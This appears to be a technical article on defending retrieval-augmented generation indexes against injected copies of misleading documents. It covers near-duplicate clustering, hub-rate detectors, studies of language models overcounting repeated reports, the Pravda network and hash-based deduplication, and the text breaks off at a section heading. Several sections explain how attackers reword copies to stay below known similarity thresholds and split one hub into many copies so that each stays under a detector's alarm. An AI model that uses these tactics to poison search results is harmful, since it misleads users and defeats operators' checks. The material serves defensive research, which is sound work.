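# Near-duplicate clustering and cluster-size score adjustment against copied documents injected into a search index

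## Search indexes, embeddings and sybil attacks

A search index is a stored collection of documents, or passages from documents, from which a search system picks its results. Many indexes accept text from people the operator doesn't know, so an attacker can write one misleading document and add many copies of it. The copies may fill several places in a list of results, or each may stay below an alarm threshold that a single, more conspicuous document would cross. One defence is near-duplicate clustering, in which software groups documents that are copies of one another, then adjusts a score for each document according to the size of its group.

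### How a search system finds passages

Search systems usually split a long document into passages, or chunks, before indexing it. They do this mainly because a single numerical representation of a document with several themes blurs the minor ones, so a search for a specific fact misses it (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026, *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*). The simplest method cuts at a fixed length and may slice a sentence in two. A sliding window addresses this by repeating the end of one passage at the start of the next.

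OpenAI's hosted search service splits documents by default into passages of 800 tokens with an overlap of 400, according to its documentation, *Retrieval* (a token is a word or a piece of a word). A 2,000-token document then becomes four passages, and neighbouring passages share half their text. Twenty copies of the document add 80 passages to the index, in four sets of twenty. A defence against copies has to allow for the overlap between passages from a single honest document.

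There are two common ways to search the passages. One is keyword retrieval, which uses an inverted index, similar to the index at the back of a book. Stanford NLP's *A first take at building an inverted index*, a page from an online textbook, describes collecting the documents, splitting the text into words, and reducing the words to a normal form, so that "Friends" becomes "friend". The index then lists the passages that contain each word. A search looks up the lists for the words in the query, and a scoring formula ranks the passages on those lists. BM25, the usual formula, gives more weight to a match on a rare word than on a common one.

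The other way is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A neural network called an encoder computes the embeddings. BGE-large, an encoder that appears repeatedly in research on these attacks, turns any passage into 1,024 numbers. The system computes the embeddings of all passages in advance, so at search time it only has to encode the query and find the nearest stored embeddings.

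"Nearest" usually means highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Some tools set their thresholds as straight-line distances instead. If both embeddings have length 1, as is common, the distance is √(2 − 2cos), so a cosine similarity threshold of 0.98 is equivalent to a distance threshold of 0.20.

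OpenAI uses the query "When did we go to the moon?" and three candidate sentences to show how far keyword similarity and embedding similarity can disagree. A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 gets 0% for keyword similarity and 65% for embedding similarity, while one about eating a delicious moon cake gets 40% and 28%. Keyword similarity here is Jaccard similarity, the number of elements two sets share divided by the total number of distinct elements in both. The result depends on what counts as an element. Counting distinct words gives the moon cake sentence 3 out of 13, or 23%, and the lunar landing sentence 7%, because it shares the word "the" with the query. The order stays the same but the values change considerably, so a Jaccard threshold means little without the counting rule.

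Many systems run both methods and merge the rankings, which is called hybrid search. Many also work in stages. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, search 21 million 100-word Wikipedia passages by keyword, keep the best 1,000, and use a slower, more exact model to narrow those to ten.

### Top-k and the answer

Those ten are the top-k, the k highest-ranked documents for a query, with k equal to 10. OpenAI also returns ten by default, and at most fifty. A document ranked k + 1 or lower has no effect on that query, so a new document must outscore the current k-th result to have any. The score it needs varies from query to query. It is high when many good passages match the query and low when few documents address the question.

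In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents that a search system retrieves. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps. First, the retriever finds the k passages most similar to the question. Then the model writes an answer with those passages as context. This lets the model use facts that were absent from its training data, such as yesterday's news or a company's own manuals. However, whoever controls the k passages can strongly influence the answer.

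A malicious passage must resemble the question closely enough to reach the top-k, and must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and they write each passage as two pieces of text joined together, one for each condition. Passages aimed at the same question may then have a good deal in common, which a defence could look for.

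### From false identities to copied documents

The term "Sybil attack", used here for the multiplication of documents, comes from peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do work for one another without a central server. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers how such networks protect themselves against hostile members. Many use redundancy, giving the same task to several machines so that one bad machine cannot spoil the result. This works only if the machines are different. Douceur distinguishes an entity, which is an actual machine or its operator, from an identity, which is the name under which it appears to others. One entity that presents many identities may receive all the copies of a task, which defeats the redundancy. Douceur calls the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack.

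Douceur's results on prevention are mostly negative. If each newcomer must prove its resources, for example by solving a computational puzzle, a machine with ten times the power of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. If the network does not test everyone at the same time, one machine can present any number of identities by solving the puzzles one after another. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones also fails, because false members can vouch for more false members. Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions that no large network can meet.

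In a search index, the author corresponds to the entity in a sybil attack, and the documents correspond to its identities. Ten documents that agree look like ten sources, but one person may have written them all. Pathak and Sharma (2026) make this comparison explicitly in *Coverage Is Not Containment* for passages that are weak individually but effective together. Lee and Kim call such passages sybils. If anything, the index is more vulnerable than the network, because documents arrive over months and nobody asks their authors to solve a puzzle.

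The operator of an index can compare the content of documents, which is an advantage over a defender in Douceur's model. An identity in that model can be just a hash of a cryptographic key, which gives no clue to its owner. An author who wants twenty documents to push one claim has to put that claim in all twenty, so similarity between texts is some evidence of a common origin, though well short of proof. Stanford NLP's *Near-duplicates and shingling*, from the 2008 edition of the same textbook, cites estimates that as many as 40% of web pages are duplicates of other pages, many of them legitimate, such as mirror sites that keep information available. The estimate is old, but a defence that treated every copy as an attack would still penalise many legitimate documents.

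### What the attacker can do

The attacker can add documents to the index but cannot alter or delete other people's. Lee and Kim make the same assumption. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source scanner for search indexes, assumes the attacker can also modify existing items. Adding copies doesn't require that ability, so the narrower assumption is enough here.

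Attackers can get documents into an index through ordinary channels. Pathak and Sharma list public wikis and forums, crawled web pages, user uploads, customer-support tickets and shared knowledge bases. Zou and colleagues add insiders who plant text in a company's private collection. Wikipedia is a borderline case for the threat model because the attacker changes an existing page, but the index receives the change through its normal intake at the next crawl, and the attacker never touches the stored collection directly. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

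Researchers make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows. Zou and colleagues study one attacker who has the retriever's parameters and another who can neither inspect nor query it. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, assume an attacker who knows the retriever and the target questions but not the internals of the language model. Pathak and Sharma give the attacker the encoder, the check applied to incoming documents and the check's threshold. A designer does best to assume that the attacker knows the encoder, because many systems use one that anybody can download. An attacker who has the encoder can measure how similar each draft is to the target question and to the other drafts before submitting anything. If the attacker also knows the threshold, they can reword the copies until their similarity to one another falls below it.

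An attacker can make the copies with little effort. In Pathak and Sharma's attack, taking every place in the top k for one query requires about k short passages, or ten when k is 10. This number does not rise with the size of the index, because only passages close to the query compete for those places. The attacker can also get around upload rate limits by spreading the additions over time and across several accounts. Rewording the copies takes little extra computation. Lee and Kim generated their passages with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with freely available weights.

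### Four kinds of copy

Suppose a fraudster wants customers of Halden, a fictional maker of household appliances, to call a fake refund line. The original document contains one sentence: "To get a refund for your Halden heater, call 555-0142 before the end of March." The fraudster can copy it in four ways. The last column gives each copy's Jaccard similarity to the original, counting distinct words and ignoring capitals and punctuation.

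| Kind of copy | Text | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | To get a refund for your Halden heater, call 555-0142 before the end of March. | 1.00 |
| Lightly edited | To get a refund for your Halden heater, please call 555-0142 before the end of March. | 0.94 |
| Templated | To get a refund for your Halden kettle, call 555-0142 before the end of June. | 0.76 |
| Reworded | Halden heater owners who want their money back should ring 555-0142 by 31 March. | 0.16 |

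Light edits often happen without malice. Stanford NLP gives the example of two web pages that differ only in the date and time of the last change. A templated copy keeps a fixed text and varies a few slots, here the product and the month. The variation can help the attacker, since the kettle version will answer questions about kettles, but honest companies write their refund notices the same way. A reworded copy keeps the claim and the telephone number and changes nearly everything else.

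Whether any of these is a near-duplicate depends on the measure and the threshold. At a word-level Jaccard threshold of 0.9, the lightly edited sentence counts as a near-duplicate but the templated sentence does not. At 0.7, both do. The reworded sentence scores 0.16, which two unrelated notices might also reach, so no sensible threshold on shared words would identify it. The pattern is the same for longer passages. In Lee and Kim's benchmark, which uses passages of about 100 words, near-identical copies have a mean Jaccard similarity of about 1.00, while reworded copies average 0.32 and no reworded pair exceeds 0.60.

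### Two scores that move in opposite directions

After grouping the copies, a defence can adjust a suspicion score or a ranking weight, and the choice matters because raising them has opposite effects. A suspicion score estimates how likely a document or cluster is to be malicious, so a higher score makes a flag more likely. A ranking weight is a factor that increases a document's influence over results or answers as it rises. The scanner by Habler and colleagues makes both kinds of adjustment. Its detectors give each item a suspicion score, and a separate, optional step subtracts a penalty from the similarity scores of flagged items to lower them in the results. Jiao and colleagues give suspicion scores to whole clusters and remove the cluster with the highest score.

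Confusing the ranking weight with the suspicion score can make a defence help the attacker. Suppose twenty copies of the Halden notice each have a suspicion score of 12, and the alarm goes off at 10. Each copy also has a similarity of 0.80 to a customer's question, and the top-k cutoff is 0.68. Halving the ranking weight lowers the similarity to 0.40, so all twenty drop out of the results. Halving the suspicion score lowers it to 6, so the alarm doesn't go off and the copies stay in the results. An instruction to "downweight large clusters" could mean either operation, and Habler and colleagues describe their deduplication detector in much the same words.

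### The order of the steps

A defence starts with the copies that are easiest to find. It hashes the text of every passage to group exact copies, and uses a more tolerant kind of hash to group lightly edited ones. A nearest-neighbour search over the embeddings then finds reworded copies, but it takes more computation and produces more false alarms. Next, the defence discounts boilerplate such as menus, disclaimers and form wording, because otherwise a thousand legitimate pages with the same disclaimer would form one large, suspicious cluster. Cluster size is useful only after this step, when the designer can choose a formula for how it changes the suspicion score or the ranking weight. The designer must also decide whether to run the check when documents arrive or when a query retrieves them, since different information is available at each point. Finally, the designer tests the defence on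 all four kinds of copy and on many legitimate duplicates.

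## What an attacker gains by adding copies

By adding copies, an attacker can occupy more places in the search results, lower each document's suspicion score, and gain more influence over the answer a language model writes. Two or three copies may be enough to sway a model, but hiding a conspicuous document among its own copies can take a hundred or more.

### More places in the results

A query returns k documents, so m copies can hold at most min(m, k) of the places. If h legitimate documents score higher than the copies, k − h places remain, and the copies hold min(m, k − h) of them.

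Suppose k is 10 and a customer asks how to get a refund for a Halden heater. Three pages from the company's own site score higher than the fraudster's notice. A single notice takes one place and leaves six for other passages, one of which might be a forum post warning about the fake number. Seven copies of the notice take all seven remaining places, so none of those six passages is retrieved.

Any further copies don't appear in the results at first, but they replace those the operator deletes. If the fraudster has added twenty and the operator deletes the seven that appear, the next seven move up. After the operator deletes those, the remaining six all appear. Deleting copies as customers report them is therefore slow, and the operator does better to find the whole group at once.

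An exact copy has the same embedding as the original, so it gets the same score for every query. If the original scores too low for the top ten, so do all its copies. Rewording the copies can help the attacker, since each version gets a slightly different score and the best of twenty may reach the top ten even if the original doesn't. Overlapping passages can also help. If the refund number is in text that two neighbouring passages share, each copy of a long document may supply two passages that match the question, in which case four copies are enough to fill the seven places.

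### Lower scores for each document

Some detectors flag documents that turn up too often. The main detector in the scanner by Habler and colleagues measures a document's hub rate, the share of test queries for which it appears in the top-k. A document with an unusually high hub rate across varied queries is called a hub. Hubs also arise naturally in embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, so a high hub rate justifies inspecting a document but doesn't prove an attack. Habler and colleagues give hub rates of 20–50% or more for malicious hubs and 2–5% for normal documents.

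The scanner needs a wide range of queries to measure this. In the experiments it used 10,000 per scan. Half were embeddings of randomly chosen documents, and half were centres of document clusters, which spread the queries over all the topics in the index. For each query, the scanner retrieved the 20 nearest documents and counted how often each document appeared, giving more weight to high positions and close matches.

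It then converts each hub rate into a z-score, a measure of how far the rate lies from what is typical. The usual formula for a median-based z-score is:

z = (hub rate − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances between each document's hub rate and the median hub rate. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable with a standard deviation. Habler and colleagues treat scores above 5 as potential threats.

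The median is useful here because a hub inflates the mean and the standard deviation, which makes the hub look less extreme. For example, eleven documents might have hub rates of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 30%. The mean is 5.7% and the standard deviation is 7.7 points, so the hub is only 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The median is 3% and the MAD is 1 point, so the median-based score is 27/1.48, or about 18.

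To test the scanner, Habler and colleagues planted hubs in three collections of about 5,000 items each. They set an alert budget, the share of items a reviewer has time to check, and measured recall, the share of planted hubs that scored high enough to fall within that budget. Two collections contained images, with ten planted hubs each. With a budget of 0.2%, or ten items, the scanner found nine of the ten hubs. With twice that budget, it found all ten, along with ten false alarms. In the third collection, which contained financial texts, the five planted hubs were the five highest-scoring items.

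Those figures come from several detectors combined. On one of the image collections, the hub-rate detector alone found eight of the ten hubs at the 0.2% budget. Adding a detector that measures how widely a document's queries spread across topics raised this to all ten, although the main results list nine at the same budget.

The scanner also ran on a million ordinary web passages with no planted attack. The 99.9th-percentile score was 5.0, whereas the planted hubs in the smaller collections scored 13 to 17. The gap is wide, but the scores come from different indexes.

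Detection gets worse as hubs make up more of the index. Habler and colleagues measured this for the hub-rate detector using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious document scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Collection | Up to 2% malicious | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (images) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
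| MS-COCO (images) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FiQA (financial texts) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| CodeSearchNet (program code) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| PubMed (medical abstracts) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Habler and colleagues explain the fall by a shift in the baseline, because a high hub rate is less unusual when an index contains many hubs. Crowding may also contribute. With k = 20, each query has only 20 places, so 100 hubs can have an average hub rate of at most 20%. For 1,500 hubs, which would be 30% of an index of 5,000, the maximum average is 1.3%.

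They consider malicious shares of 10% to 30% unlikely, and easier to catch by watching how fast documents arrive. This is reasonable for an index of a million passages, where 10% is 100,000 passages. But in a customer-support index of 2,000 passages, 5% is only 100.

#### Splitting one hub into many copies

An attacker can use crowding on purpose. Suppose that k is 10, that a document reaches 30% of the test queries, and that its copies outrank everything else on those queries. Up to ten copies fit into the results together, so each of them still has a hub rate of 30%. Beyond ten, the copies have to share the places. If they share evenly, each has a hub rate of

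30% × min(m, 10) / m

| Copies | Places held per query | Hub rate of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 6 | 6 | 30% |
| 10 | 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 10 | 15% |
| 60 | 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% |

Six copies leave the attacker worse off than one, because the detector raises six alarms instead of one. With a hundred copies, each copy falls within the range that Habler and colleagues give for normal documents, and together the copies still fill every place in the results for 30% of the queries.

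Templated copies can lower the hub rate with fewer documents. The attacker writes ten variants and aims each at a different tenth of the affected queries, with one notice for heaters, one for kettles, and so on. Each variant then appears for 3% of all queries, but the attacker holds one place per query instead of ten. Holding all ten places at a hub rate of 3% takes a hundred documents, whether or not they are templated.

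The variants are easier to find if the operator scans one topic at a time. Habler and colleagues tested this with ten malicious hubs aimed at particular topics and fifteen harmless hubs that appeared for all kinds of queries. With a budget of ten alerts, a scan over all queries caught no malicious hubs because harmless ones filled the list. A scan limited to queries on the targeted topic caught all ten. Similarly, a kettle notice that appears for 3% of all queries may appear for nearly every query about kettle refunds. Scanning by topic works only if the operator's topics are about as narrow as the attacker's.

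A hundred copies may not split appearances in the results evenly, because exact copies have identical scores and an index may return tied documents in a fixed order, such as order of arrival. The same ten copies then appear every time, each with a hub rate of 30%, and the other ninety never appear. The detector catches those ten, but the next ten take their place once the operator removes them. Light edits break the ties, but one version may then be closest to most of the queries and become conspicuous. The copies split appearances evenly only if the index breaks ties randomly or the edits make each copy rank best for different queries.

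A hub rate of 3% is unremarkable only if ordinary documents reach it, and that also depends on the size of the index. Every query returns k documents, so the hub rates of all N documents add up to k and average k/N. With k = 20 and 5,000 documents, as in the scanner's tests, the average is 0.4%, well below the 2–5% that Habler and colleagues call normal. In an index of a million passages with k = 10, the average is 0.001%, so a copy at 3% would be retrieved 3,000 times as often as the average passage.

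Splitting therefore works well against a fixed alarm threshold, but it is a poor way to hide a very broad hub in a large index. In the example, the attacker would need 1,500 copies to bring each one's hub rate down to 0.2%, the average for an index of 5,000 documents with k = 10. The Halden fraudster only wants to reach customers who ask about refunds, so a notice aimed at them has a low hub rate from the start and there is no need to split it. Habler and colleagues note that their detector may miss attacks with low hub rates.

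Splitting also doesn't change the share of queries for which at least one copy appears, which is still 30% for the hundred copies. A defence that groups the copies first can measure this share for the whole group, and the scanner has a separate deduplication detector that looks for such groups.

### More weight in the answer

Copies can also affect the conclusions a language model draws from the results. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false before anyone reports it, and that a report is right 65% of the time. One report in favour makes the odds 0.65/0.35, or 1.86 to 1, which is a probability of 65%. Ten independent reports in favour make the odds (0.65/0.35)^10, or about 488 to 1, which is a probability of 99.8%. If the ten reports are copies of one, the correct probability is still 65%, and a model that counts them separately will give the claim far too high a probability.

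Reports that share a source without being exact copies count for more than one report but less than the same number of independent ones. If their errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ, n reports are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) starts from this standard result. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than two.

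#### Copies of news reports

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether language models count copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that no model could know the answer from training. Each prompt contained one or more short reports of a claim from invented news outlets, and the model had to answer true or false. Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story and counted as one source. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows the share they accepted with reports.

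| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 different wordings | 3 copies with note | 10 copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Three copies had a very large effect on the two smaller models. For Llama 3.2, 52 of the 80 claims changed from rejected to accepted, and none changed the other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly every claim based on one report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

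The smaller models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain this for phi4, which accepted 93% of claims when the prompt contained three copies and seven unrelated reports. Llama 3.2 fell to 40% in that test, so length or distraction may partly explain its drop. An attacker who fills every place in the results may therefore persuade a smaller model less often than one who stops at three copies, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not accept fewer claims with ten.

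Rewording made the copies more persuasive to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted all 80 claims when the three reports were worded differently. The difference was not significant for phi4, and rewording made the copies less persuasive to Llama 3.2. An attacker who rewords copies to avoid detection by text comparison therefore also makes them more persuasive to some models.

The models also accepted more claims when the copies came from different outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the claims and phi4 accepted 90% when the three copies came from three outlets, compared with none and 62% when they all came from one. An attacker can get around this easily by inventing outlet names or registering several domains. Acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when identical copies carried the names of famous outlets (Reuters, AP and BBC News).

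The note about the shared source had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim when the note was present, including true claims about invented people. If it had counted the copies as one source, its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%, the rate for a single report without a note. The note seems to have worked as a general warning instead, and a wrong note would suppress accurate news.

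Metales and colleagues also tried a table that listed the outlet and original source of each report, without any instruction. Acceptance of three copies fell to 42% for Llama 3.2, 49% for Flash and 1% for Pro, but stayed at 88% for phi4. When the three reports had different wordings and a note described them as rewrites of one story, acceptance was 36% for Pro and 97% for Flash. Labelling copies may help with some models, but operators would have to test it on the model they use.

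Copies still raised acceptance when phi4 could answer "unsure" instead of having to choose between true and false. It called 33% of the false claims true after one report and 96% after three copies. Prior knowledge gave some protection. For false claims about facts that a model could know, acceptance rose from 7% with no report to 24% with three copies for phi4, and from 6% to 31% for Flash.

Metales and colleagues also tested how much an attacker loses when a defence collapses the copies. They simulated a stream of news in which each false claim had one original report and ten verbatim copies. Phi4 accepted 57% of the false claims when it was given all the reports that had arrived, up to ten, and 33% when it was given only one report from each detected group of copies. Flash's acceptance rate fell only from 75% to 65%, as expected, because it accepts most claims after a single report.

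The detector in that simulation linked 92% of copies to their group. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. A missed copy looks like a second source, so adding copies helps the attacker somewhat when the detector is imperfect.

#### Repetition against credible sources

Nothing contradicted the claims in those tests. In a real index, an attacker's copies often appear next to a genuine document that contradicts them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) examined this case in *Whose Facts Win?*, using 13 open-weight models from four families. They made pairs of small tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and each table named a source. They measured how the sources changed the probability that a model gave to each answer.

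With one table on each side, most models favoured government and newspaper sources over individuals and social-media users. Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a majority from social media, in three ways:

- Two identical tables named two different social-media users. All 13 models now favoured the social-media answer, and the average shift in preference was 33.9 percentage points.
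- A single table named both users. The models kept their preference for the government source, and the shift was only 6.2 points.
- Two identical tables named the same user. All the models again favoured the repeated answer, with a shift of 30.0 points.

Most of the effect therefore came from seeing the text twice. A second supporter added little unless the text was repeated, and repeating the text had nearly the same effect without a second supporter. This differs somewhat from the news experiment, where three copies from one outlet didn't persuade Llama 3.2. The tasks were different, since one asked whether an unsupported claim was true and the other required a choice between two conflicting records. Relying on a model to ignore repetition from a single source would be unwise.

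Schuster and colleagues instructed models to weigh the credibility of the sources and not be influenced by repetition. This reduced the bias, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order of preference. It worked better to train Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with an instruction about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in a comparison between government sources and text with no source, while keeping 72.5% of the original preference for the government.

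The trained model also resisted repetition from types of source it had not seen in training, though the test covered only one small model and short tables. Schuster and colleagues point out that removing the duplicates would also have worked in their simple setting. They expect deduplication to be harder in a real collection, where copies are less obvious and it may be wrong to ignore who published them.

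#### Models that discount copies correctly

Some recent models can count dependent reports almost perfectly if the prompt states how the reports depend on one another. Shao and colleagues gave models puzzles with an exact answer, in which two sources each issue three reports about a yes-or-no fact and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt states which reports share a source and how dependent they are. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as 3 independent reports if they are fully independent, 1.70 at a dependence level of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if they are always identical.

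Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Other models overcounted repeated reports. When the three reports from a source were always identical, and so should have counted as one, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them a weight of 2.9, Qwen2.5-32B a weight of 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B a weight of 5.5. GPT-6 Luna's answers instead stayed too close to the starting probability, which means it underused the reports in general.

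Shao and colleagues then added an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were identical, this reduced Haiku's typical error from about 18 percentage points to 3. When the reports were independent, it raised the typical error of Opus and Sol from almost nothing to 21 points, because they followed the instruction exactly and discarded good evidence. An operator who adds this instruction to every prompt may make a strong model less accurate.

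These puzzles are much easier than a search index, where nobody knows in advance which documents share an author. With full information, Opus and Sol came within 0.001 of the exact answer in all 998 cases. When the prompt left out the exact parameters but still described the dependence in words, Opus came that close in only 319 of the same cases and Sol in 435.

A defence can supply some of the missing information by grouping documents before the model reads them. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, describe a method that combines the content of each group and gives it one limited contribution. They identify two main errors: splitting a group, which lets one source count several times, and merging separate groups, which discards independent evidence.

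Text similarity is an imperfect guide to whether documents come from the same evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) found that the results of a method for removing duplicate reports depended strongly on how the reports presented their content and hardly at all on whether they shared evidence.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a real example of large-scale republication. Its pro-Russian websites mostly repeat material from Russian state media and social-media channels. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024, when the network had more than 190 sites in several languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into language models' training data than to attract human readers. The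 model's developers removed the network's sites from their own training data.

Pulse-Z cites a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, that put the network's output at about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, with a later peak of 23,000. An estimate of 3.6 million articles for 2024 would average nearly 10,000 a day. At either rate, the network could expose web crawlers to the same story many times.

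Whether this changes what chatbots tell people is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues criticised the audit for not publishing all its questions, using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

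They ran their own test in April 2025, asking four chatbots the same 13 questions four times from each of two locations. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a site in the network. Only four answers cited the network in support of a false claim. An informal retest by UTS (2025), an Australian university, had similar results. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

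Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, either taken from NewsGuard's list or written to match particular stories on the network's sites. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if the network had influenced the models generally, the citations should have appeared across all types of question.

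The average is low, but the chatbots differed widely. Nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, which may have cited the network in as many as two in five of its 80 answers to the narrow questions.

A later audit, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), found much higher rates when it tested only data voids, topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of their answers, respectively, with 128 answers from each model. Because of this choice of topics, the rates are a poor guide to everyday questions. The audit also covered more than the Pravda network. The choice of questions probably explains a good deal of the gap between 5% and 70%, though the models and the definition of a bad answer also differed.

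The data-void explanation does not rule out deliberate manipulation. Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russian politics, argues that the explanation is compatible with NewsGuard's finding, since propaganda spreads most easily where reliable information is scarce. Counting the result places supports this argument. Many legitimate passages outrank the copies on a well-covered topic, leaving few places, but when nobody else covers a topic, h is zero and the copies can take all k places. An attacker who publishes millions of articles on obscure subjects will cover many such topics, or can create them by inventing an event.

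None of these audits varied the number of copies, so they don't show how much republishing an article adds when no other source covers its topic. One article might have been enough in many cases. A July 2026 study by the think tank Demos suggests that a large network is not essential. It examined claims from another Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, in 3,000 answers from five models. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from.

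## Grouping exact and lightly edited copies by text hash

Verbatim copies take the least computation to find. A hash function turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and identical texts always produce the same value, so software can group exact copies without comparing documents to each other. Other hash functions are designed to give lightly edited copies the same or similar values.

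### Exact copies

Before hashing, the software normalises the text to remove differences that a reader wouldn't notice. It strips HTML tags, changes capitals to lower case and reduces each run of spaces and line breaks to one space. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, can encode the same visible text in several ways. For example, é can be a single character or an e followed by an accent. A standard procedure called NFKC merges these two forms. NFKC doesn't remove zero-width spaces, which are invisible, or replace the Cyrillic letter а, which looks just like a Latin a. An attacker can use either one to change a copy's hash, so the operator needs extra rules for them.

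Normalisation can also remove differences that matter. Replacing every number with a placeholder will group templated copies with different dates, but it will also make a genuine Halden refund notice identical to a fake one with a different telephone number. The operator should keep the original text and use the normalised version only for hashing.

The rules also have to stay the same for as long as the index is in use. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *PUFFER*, which describes a system for removing duplicates from growing collections of training text. If an operator changes a rule, new hashes no longer match old ones, and the operator has to rehash the whole collection.

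The hashed text should exclude titles, author names, dates and web addresses, because an attacker can vary them without changing the body. Hashing passages as well as whole documents can help catch lightly edited copies. Suppose the system splits a document into four overlapping passages of fixed length. If an attacker swaps one token near the end, the document's hash changes but three of the four passage hashes stay the same. If the attacker inserts a token at the start, every boundary moves and all four passage hashes change. If the system splits at paragraph breaks instead, only the edited paragraph's passage hash changes.

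The usual hash function is SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit value. Among a billion different texts, the chance that at least two share a value by accident is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰, and there is no publicly known way to construct such a pair on purpose. With a weaker function, an attacker might be able to write a text with the same value as a legitimate document, and the software would treat the two as copies.

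Once every text has a hash value, the software sorts the values and groups equal ones. Changing a single character changes the value, so the edited copy is no longer grouped with the original. For example, the SHA-256 value of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Lower-casing both texts before hashing makes them match, but it doesn't help if someone adds "please" to the Halden notice. Comparing the two notices' values doesn't reveal that the texts are nearly identical.

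The scanner by Habler and colleagues groups exact copies only when every indexed item has a text-hash field. An operator whose index lacks this field has to add it, preferably by computing the hash when each document arrives.

Exact grouping should come first because it leaves less work for the slower methods. In the pipeline described in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a language model, exact hashing removed about two-thirds of the documents, and a search for near-duplicates then removed about a quarter of the rest. Exact grouping also keeps identical copies from overloading the near-duplicate search. A thousand identical copies form 499,500 pairs, which the search might have to check one by one, but exact grouping reduces the copies to a single text with a count of 1,000.

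### The duplicate-text filter in PoisonedRAG

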